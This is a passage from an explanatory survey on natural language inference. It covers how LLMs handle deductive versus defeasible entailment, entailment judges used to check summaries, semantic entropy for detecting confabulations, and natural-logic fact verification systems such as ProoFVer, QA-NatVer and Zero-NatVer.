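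One might object that agreement with the majority is the wrong goal. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, describe the labels of ordinary NLI datasets as "entailment by democracy", because they record what typical annotators take to follow. Psychologists have documented many systematic errors in human reasoning. If the labels contain these errors, a model can get a high score by reproducing them, and the dataset has no standard for identifying them as errors.

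The main reply comes from Arkoudas and Batzoglou themselves, who say that such labels are reasonable if the aim is to study entailment in everyday language. Whether "Most of the passengers survived" conveys that some died is a question about how people use "most", so the right evidence is people's judgments rather than formal logic.

The objection still rules out one common use of these datasets, which is to treat the score as a measure of how well a model reasons. While models were worse at logic than the annotators, a model that matched the annotators' labels more often was generally also reasoning better. But a model like GPT-5 can follow an exact convention through thousands of syllogisms without a mistake, so the majority label is sometimes less reliable than the model's answer. Korman and colleagues' requirement that the reader be justified only partly solves this problem, since someone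 would still have to decide when the annotators are wrong.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou's solution is to avoid ordinary language. In their test, ProofGrid, models write and check proofs in symbolic logic, and a program verifies each step. Background knowledge can't help, and only one notion of validity applies, so a wrong step is unambiguously an error. On one of the basic proof-writing tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 94% right and GPT-4.1 got 35%. OpenAI's o3 got only 22% on a harder one.

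### Inability or the wrong standard?

A model that gives a wrong answer about validity in ordinary language may be unable to make the deduction, or it may be answering a different question. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Kirkpatrick and Sterken, 2025) makes the clearest attempt to separate these two explanations. A *generic* is a statement that tolerates exceptions, such as "Birds fly". Together with "Tweety is a bird", it supports the conclusion that Tweety flies, but only defeasibly.

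Kirkpatrick and Sterken tested 28 models from 2023 and 2024 on 20 patterns of reasoning with generics. Many models did well when asked what one can defeasibly or reasonably infer. The best, Claude 3 Opus, was right 96.5% of the time on the uncontroversial patterns. For eight patterns, Kirkpatrick and Sterken also asked whether the conclusion follows deductively, first from the generic and then from the same statement with "all". The table gives the average percentage of correct answers for three of these patterns, with the correct answer in brackets.

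| Premises and conclusion | Defeasibly, from the generic | Deductively, from the generic | Deductively, with "all" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds fly; Tweety is a bird; so Tweety flies | 80.5 (yes) | 25.1 (no) | 74.8 (yes) |
| Adults have driving licenses; Mary has none; so Mary isn't an adult | 80.3 (yes) | 34.5 (no) | 69.3 (yes) |
| Birds fly; Tweety is a bird; Tweety doesn't fly; so Tweety flies | 87.0 (no) | 90.2 (no) | 7.0 (yes) |

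In the first row, the models answered "yes" about 80%, 75% and 75% of the time. Neither changing "defeasibly" to "deductively" nor adding "all" made much difference. A general tendency to answer "yes" can't explain this, since the models usually answered "no" in the third row. Kirkpatrick and Sterken suggest that the models may ignore the difference between the two standards, or may treat "Birds fly" as "All birds fly". Their experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Asking whether the conclusion follows deductively from "Most birds fly" would help, because "most" allows exceptions on any reading.

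The 7% in the last row comes from a pattern whose premises contradict each other when "all" is added. "Yes" is correct there only because a contradiction strictly entails everything, and most readers would also refuse to conclude that Tweety flies just after reading that she doesn't. The same problem affects a pattern in which all heavy blocks are on the table and one heavy block is not. Where adding "all" leaves the premises consistent, the models were right between 65% and 75% of the time. Kirkpatrick and Sterken regard the wide variation in the "all" column as a sign that the models handle "all" inconsistently, but the low figures are better evidence that the models answer as ordinary readers would than that they can't reason with "all".

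Asking for step-by-step reasoning made many of the better models worse at the defeasible questions. Among those that had scored above 75%, accuracy fell by about 11 points on average, though the two versions of GPT-4o improved. In the wrong answers that Kirkpatrick and Sterken inspected, models often treated exceptions as counterexamples or applied a strict deductive standard when the question required a weaker one. Similarly, Qwen3-8B became stricter about syllogisms after it was trained to reason at length.

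Other experiments find real weakness in deduction. Kartáč and colleagues had a four-billion-parameter model translate syllogisms into first-order logic, and a theorem prover then judged their validity with 95.8% accuracy. When the model judged the formulas itself, accuracy fell to 79.2%. The translations were good enough for the prover, so the trouble lay in the model's deduction. Believability still seems to have played a part, because the formulas kept words such as "computer" as predicate names, and the content effect rose from 2.3 to 20.2. Replacing those names with arbitrary letters would show how much of the weakness remains.

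Arkoudas and Batzoglou found that models often wrote proofs containing an invalid step, yet rejected the same step when asked about it on its own. Such a model can recognize the error but doesn't reliably avoid it when writing a long proof. A test of single inferences would miss this problem, and a test that scores only complete proofs would make it look as if the model couldn't recognize the error.

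A more direct test would be to ask a model, for each of the hundred pairs from the beginning of this section, whether the hypothesis must be true and, separately, whether a reader would be justified in inferring it. A model that has both standards and can choose between them will change its answer on the 20 likely pairs and keep it on the other 80. If both sets of answers match the reader's, the model is using the wrong standard for the first question. If it rejects valid inferences under both questions, the problem is deduction or reading, and rewriting the same arguments with letters can show which. Kirkpatrick and Sterken's matched questions come closest to this design, but much stronger models have since replaced the ones they tested.

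## Using entailment judgements to check what language models write

Besides testing models on entailment labels, researchers can use entailment to check what models write. To check a summary, they treat the source text as the premise and each sentence of the summary as a hypothesis, and call a sentence unsupported if the source doesn't entail it. To decide whether two answers mean the same thing, they check whether each entails the other. The program that makes these judgements, usually an NLI model or a prompted language model, is called an *entailment judge*.

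### What counts as unsupported

Suppose a news report contains the sentence "Firefighters carried Ana Ruiz out of the burning flat, and an ambulance took her to hospital." A language model summarizes it in three sentences:

| Summary | Follows validly? | Would a typical reader infer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ana Ruiz was in a burning flat | yes | yes |
| She was injured | no | yes |
| The fire started in the kitchen | no | no |

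Ruiz may have been unhurt and gone to hospital only for a check. A judge that requires validity therefore marks two of the three sentences as unsupported, while one that accepts what a typical reader would infer marks only one. If Ruiz turns out to be unhurt, the summary is wrong even though the reporter wrote nothing false, so a newspaper would probably want the stricter check.

A stricter check does not always catch more errors, though. "30 people died" entails "27 people died", so a summary with the lower figure passes a strict check. A good checker would have to be strict about added facts and also account for what a sentence suggests to an ordinary reader.

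### Semantic entropy

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, used entailment in both directions to estimate when a language model's answer is unreliable. A model that has no good basis for an answer will often give a different one each time. Counting different answers is too crude, however, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" would count as a disagreement. *Semantic entropy* measures how widely the answers are spread over different meanings:

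1. Sample several answers to the same question, with some randomness.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each entails the other in the context of the question. (Without the question, "Paris" is not even a statement.)
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group and compute the entropy over the groups.

If p(c) is the total probability of group c, then

SE = − Σ p(c) ln p(c).

This is the entropy used earlier for divided labels, with natural logarithms in place of base 2. In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. Treating these as three different answers gives an entropy of 0.94. Grouping the first two gives

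−(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.095 + 0.230 ≈ 0.33.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, tested semantic entropy on five sets of questions. They also tested a version that needs no probabilities and uses only the share of sampled answers in each group. Their main measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790 over 30 combinations of model and task, compared with 0.691 for entropy without grouping.

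They extended the method to longer texts by splitting 21 biographies written by GPT-4 into 150 factual claims, 45 of them false. For each claim, a model generated six questions that the claim could answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times, and the claim's score was the average entropy over the questions. This detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

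The method cannot detect an error that a model makes every time. If all ten sampled answers are "London", the entropy is zero even if that answer is wrong. Farquhar and colleagues therefore claim to detect only *confabulations*, which are wrong answers that vary arbitrarily between samples.

### How the judge changes the number

One of their own failures shows how much the result depends on how answers are grouped. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model answered "in 1998" once and "on 1 October 1998" twice. The full date entails the year, but not the reverse, so a judge that requires entailment in both directions makes two groups. This gave an entropy of 0.64, where a single group would have given zero, and the method wrongly flagged the answer as a confabulation.

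For the biographies, Farquhar and colleagues used a looser rule, because their NLI model missed some entailments. Two answers counted as the same if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other. Suppose the question is how many passengers survived a crash, and a model answers, in this order, "Most of them", "Most, but not all" and "All of them". Counting each answer equally, three possible judges give three different results:

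| Judge | Groups | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| valid inference, both directions | each answer on its own | 1.10 |
| typical reader, both directions | "Most of them" with "Most, but not all"; "All of them" | 0.64 |
| valid inference, one direction enough | all three together | 0 |

The first judge separates "Most of them" from "Most, but not all" because "most" only suggests "not all". The third groups all three answers together because the other two both entail "Most of them", but that grouping hides a conflict over whether anyone died. The second judge's grouping seems the most sensible here, although it depends on an implicature.

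The third result also depends on the order of the answers because, to save time, the program compares each new answer with only one member of each existing group. If "All of them" comes first, "Most, but not all" contradicts it and starts a second group, and the entropy is 0.64 again. Farquhar and colleagues justify the shortcut on the grounds that sameness of meaning is transitive. Valid entailment in both directions is transitive, but the looser rule isn't, and neither is textual entailment.

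The tests used for equivalence in meaning also don't exactly match its definition. Kuhn and colleagues say that two sentences mean the same if they logically imply each other, but they tested this with an NLI model trained on MNLI, whose labels record what annotators were willing to infer. Farquhar and colleagues mostly asked GPT-3.5 whether one answer "semantically entails" another, so the standard applied depends on GPT-3.5.

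Kuhn and colleagues checked their judge by hand on 300 generated answers and found it right about 93% of the time on one set of questions and 96% on another. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared automatic groupings of answers with a human's, and neither a prompted language model's nor an NLI model's was consistently closer. Entailment works less well when answers differ in length or detail. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024) gives the example of two correct descriptions of mammals that fail the two-way test because one adds "like humans and dogs". It proposes measuring the similarity of the answers' *embeddings* (lists of numbers that represent their meaning) instead of testing for entailment.

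Similarity scores have the opposite fault of treating different answers as equivalent. In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) changed only the key fact in correct answers, for example by replacing "Paris" with "Madrid". A general-purpose embedding model still gave the original and altered answers an average similarity of 0.91. NLI models gave an average score of only 0.29 to pairs of correct answers when one was much longer than the other, such as "It is Paris." and a full sentence naming Paris as France's capital. Given the question, those two answers entail each other by any standard, so a low score is an error.

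Hoche and colleagues trained a replacement on sampled answers that another model had marked as right or wrong. They treated two right answers to the same question as stating the same fact, and a right and a wrong answer as stating different facts. Using this model for the comparisons improved results in 120 of 126 settings, and the best version reached an average AUROC of 0.76, against 0.68 for the strongest existing method. Their standard is usefully looser than two-way entailment, because it counts "1998" and "1 October 1998" as the same if both are acceptable answers, even though the second is more specific.

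### Judging the hypothesis instead of the inference

A checker should judge a sentence by whether the source supports it, not by whether it is true. In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) tested whether models make this distinction. They first asked each model whether a hypothesis was true, false or unknown, without giving it a premise. They then asked whether a premise entailed the hypothesis.

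In one test, the researchers replaced the verb phrase of the premise with a random one. "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" entails "George Bush is a politician from Texas", but "George Bush resided in Texas" does not. By the researchers' own inspection, only about one in ten pairs altered this way still counted as entailment. A model that still answers "entailment" for the altered pair is probably relying on what it learned about Bush in training.

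LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B were respectively 1.9, 2.2 and 2.0 times as likely to wrongly label a pair as entailment when they had already labeled the hypothesis true. This resembles the content effect in syllogisms. If the same model writes a summary and checks it, a false statement that the model treats as true can get into the summary and then pass the check.

McKenna and colleagues found a second shortcut, based on word frequency. The models were 1.6 to 2.0 times as likely to wrongly accept an entailment when the premise's wording was rarer than the hypothesis's. Specific words are usually rarer than general ones, as "sprint" is rarer than "run", so the shortcut often gives the right answer. NaturalLI was designed to use word frequency to set the size of its steps.

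Later researchers have tried to reduce the first bias by replacing names with types such as "location X", or by adding examples that contradict known facts. In *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024), the model instead generates more factual examples of the same inference, and a program combines its answers to all of them. If the inference from "exports tons of" to "exports" holds for many countries and crops, the verdict depends less on the model's training data about India and rice. The size of the bias may differ in current models, since the three that McKenna and colleagues measured are now several generations old.

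### Likely additions and reported claims

De Santis, Bonetti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information*, looked at how a widely used judge treats likely additions. They had two language models, Mistral Large 2 and GPT-4o mini, extract statements from 30 short texts, including statements that the texts only implied. People classified each statement as factual (the text expresses it), deducible or wrong. An NLI model trained on MNLI then judged whether the text entailed it. The table gives the average probability of entailment for statements from two collections of texts, COPA and SocialIQA:

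| Texts and extracting model | Factual | Deducible | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPA, Mistral Large 2 | 0.95 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| COPA, GPT-4o mini | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| SocialIQA, Mistral Large 2 | 0.83 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| SocialIQA, GPT-4o mini | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.74 |

Deducible statements got less support than factual ones in every row, and most of the difference went to "neutral". So this judge is stricter than the people were, and its judgement on Ana Ruiz's injuries would probably be uncertain. In the last row, however, wrong statements got more support than deducible ones. The samples are small, so the individual errors are more informative than the averages.

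Several of the judge's errors involve reports of what someone said or expected. The judge concluded from "The sales associate accused the girl of stealing" that the girl steals. It concluded that Robin loves Kai's outfit from a text in which she tells Kai so, knowing that Kai wants her to like it. It also concluded that a man who "anticipated cold weather" experienced it. The label on the al Qaida pair in the first RTE challenge rests on the same confusion. Natural logic is less prone to this error, provided that its word list records that "accuse" implies neither that the accusation is true nor that it is false.

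These errors are hard to fix by adjusting the threshold for entailment. Raising it would remove more of the deducible statements, which people accept, but keep an accusation that the model scored as entailed with high confidence. Someone checking a summary of a court case would need the accusation removed and the deducible statements kept.

De Santis and colleagues also compared people with the two language models, which had to discard unsupported statements. For the texts about social situations, the models rejected many inferences that people accepted. For the shorter, more factual texts, people and models did not differ significantly. Students judged the social texts, while paid online workers judged the factual ones, so the difference in results between the two groups of texts may come partly from the judges.

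People and model judges also agreed fairly well in other recent comparisons. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026), a language model labelled responses as agreeing with a claim, disagreeing with it or neutral. On the 397 responses for which three human annotators had a clear majority, the model reached an F1 score of 0.93 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect).

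*Lost in Translation, Found in Other Benchmarks* (Keinan and Tsarfaty, 2026) builds a Hebrew NLI dataset from existing collections of questions, paraphrases and summaries. On 315 pairs, two human annotators scored 0.82 and 0.89 against the dataset's labels, measured by F1 averaged over the three labels. Two small commercial models, gemini-3.5-flash-lite and gpt-5.4-mini, scored 0.79 and 0.73. Contradictions were the hardest label for both the annotators and the models.

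Good agreement with a dataset's labels does not establish which standard a judge applies. Keinan and Tsarfaty label a summary as entailed by its article because a person wrote it as a summary. If the writer added something likely but unstated, the dataset still counts the summary as entailed, and a judge that rejects it is marked wrong. Anyone choosing a judge to detect such additions would need test pairs that contain them, with labels that follow the intended standard.

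### Verification by natural logic

All the judges described so far return a label or a score without a derivation that determines it. Andreas Vlachos and colleagues at Cambridge have built three systems that check claims with natural logic and produce a proof along with the verdict. Each system takes a claim and some evidence, usually from Wikipedia, and proceeds in three steps:

1. Divide the claim into short spans and align each one with a span of the evidence.
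2. Assign each aligned pair one of the seven relations, leaving out cover because it is rare.
3. Feed the relations, from left to right, into a *finite automaton*, a device that is always in one of a fixed number of states and changes state according to its next input.

The automaton is the three-state table from NaturalLI, with "supported", "refuted" and "not enough information" as its states. Strong, Aly and Vlachos (2024), in *Zero-Shot Fact Verification via Natural Logic and Large Language Models*, use the claim "Oliver Twist, a novel by Dickens, was published before The Pickwick Papers". The evidence gives 1837 as the date of the first book and 1836 as the date of the second. A proof can go like this:

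| Span of the claim | Aligned evidence | Relation of evidence to claim | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | | supported |
| Oliver Twist, a novel by Dickens | the sentence that names Charles Dickens as the author and 1837 as the year | forward entailment | supported |
| was published before | the two publication dates | alternation | refuted |
| The Pickwick Papers | The Pickwick Papers | equivalence | refuted |

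The second row is an alternation because one book cannot come out both before and after another, but the two could come out at the same time. The proof shows which part of the claim the evidence refutes.

The procedure is fragile. Suppose the last span of the claim is aligned with a longer piece of evidence, "The Pickwick Papers, published in 1836". This evidence is more specific than the claim, so a system might reasonably choose forward entailment. That would move it from the "refuted" state to "not enough information", which it can never leave. Strong and colleagues reduce this risk by preferring equivalence whenever several relations seem to fit.

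### Three systems

In *ProoFVer*, Krishna, Riedel and Vlachos (2021) trained a language model to write the aligned spans and relations. They trained it on about 145,000 claims from FEVER, a collection of claims to check against Wikipedia. FEVER contains no proofs, so they used a program that built them from word lists and databases and kept only sequences of relations that led to the correct verdict. ProoFVer's best version was right on 79.5% of the test claims, compared with 79.2% for a neural system that used the same method to find evidence.

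It scored 81.7% on a version of FEVER designed to defeat systems that judge the claim without the evidence, compared with 68.5% for the next best system. This is encouraging given what McKenna and colleagues found, although the result concerns habits learned from one dataset rather than general knowledge about the world.

*QA-NatVer* (Aly, Strong and Vlachos, 2023) needed only 32 training claims. It chooses the relation between two spans by asking a language model yes-or-no questions, such as whether one is a paraphrase of the other. It scored 64.0% on FEVER, or 70.3% with a stronger language model. ProoFVer scored 36.2% with the same 32 claims and 78.5% with its full training.

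Aly and colleagues then had people check 114 relations from proofs of 20 claims on which both systems gave the same verdict. QA-NatVer's relations were correct in 87.8% of cases and ProoFVer's in 63.4%. Even when two aligned spans were identical, ProoFVer failed to choose equivalence about 16% of the time. Aly and colleagues suspect that it learned shortcuts to the right verdict from its automatically generated proofs. ProoFVer's proofs are *faithful*, in the sense that the relations alone determine the verdict, but the relations can still be wrong, so a reader has to check them as well as the verdict.

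Strong and colleagues' system, Zero-NatVer, requires no training on proofs at all. A general language model, Llama3-8B, does the dividing, aligning and relation-choosing. Strong and colleagues compared it with simply asking the same model for a verdict:

| Claims | Zero-NatVer | Asking directly |
|---|---|---|
| Climate | 51.1% | 58.6% |
| Science | 58.3% | 57.0% |
| Public health | 70.0% | 78.2% |
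| Claims needing several pieces of evidence | 60.3% | 57.0% |
| Danish | 62.6% | 61.7% |
| Chinese | 53.2% | 24.0% |
| Arabic | 57.4% | 64.0% |
| Russian and Ukrainian | 86.6% | 88.0% |

Each method is ahead on four of the eight collections. The direct prompt's score on Chinese is worse than guessing among three labels, which suggests that it failed there for some unrelated reason. On the four English collections, asking directly is about three points better on average, so using proofs lowers accuracy modestly, at least with this model, which is small by current standards.

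### Where the proofs fail

Alignment causes many of the errors. In one example, QA-NatVer checks the claim that the novelist Anne Rice "was incapable of writing" against evidence that she wrote four books. If it splits the phrase into "was incapable" and "of writing", neither half has a clear relation to its piece of the evidence, and the verdict is "not enough information". If it keeps the phrase as a single span, the phrase is clearly the negation of the evidence. QA-NatVer therefore tries spans of several lengths, and its accuracy falls by 7.7 points when it doesn't.

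Other errors come from expressions that work across several spans. ProoFVer found one negation in "neither a drama" and another in "nor comedy", and the two cancelled out, so it accepted the claim that the series *Psych* is neither, although the evidence calls it a comedy drama. It ignored "mistakenly" in a claim that people mistakenly attribute a song to its actual performer. It also compared the start and end dates of North Vietnam separately. This produced two alternations and so the verdict "not enough information", although one wrong date was enough to refute the claim.

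Zero-NatVer deals with some of these problems by having the language model explain each alignment. In the Oliver Twist example, the model writes that the evidence refutes "was published before" because the book came out afterwards. A program searches the explanation for words of support or refutation and then considers only the relations that fit. Without these signals, accuracy falls by 6.8 points on average, and by almost 15 on the public health claims. But the language model then compares 1836 with 1837 internally, so the comparison doesn't appear in the proof. Any bias towards familiar statements could enter at the same point.

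Readers of the proofs can also add knowledge that is not in the text. Krishna and colleagues asked people to predict ProoFVer's verdicts from either its proofs or the evidence alone. People were right 82% of the time with the proofs and 69% without them. But when the verdict was "not enough information", the proofs hardly helped (67% against 65%), because people often filled the gap in the evidence with what they already knew.

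A proof also leaves open how strict the check should be. Suppose Zero-NatVer has to check "Ana Ruiz was injured" and aligns "was injured" with "an ambulance took her to hospital". To test for forward entailment, it asks the language model whether the ambulance phrase, taken as a premise, makes the injury phrase hold. A strict "no" leads to independence and "not enough information". A "yes", which many readers would give, leads to forward entailment and "supported", and the automaton then treats a likely inference as if it were valid. However, the proof records that decision on its own line, so an editor can find it and check whether she was injured.
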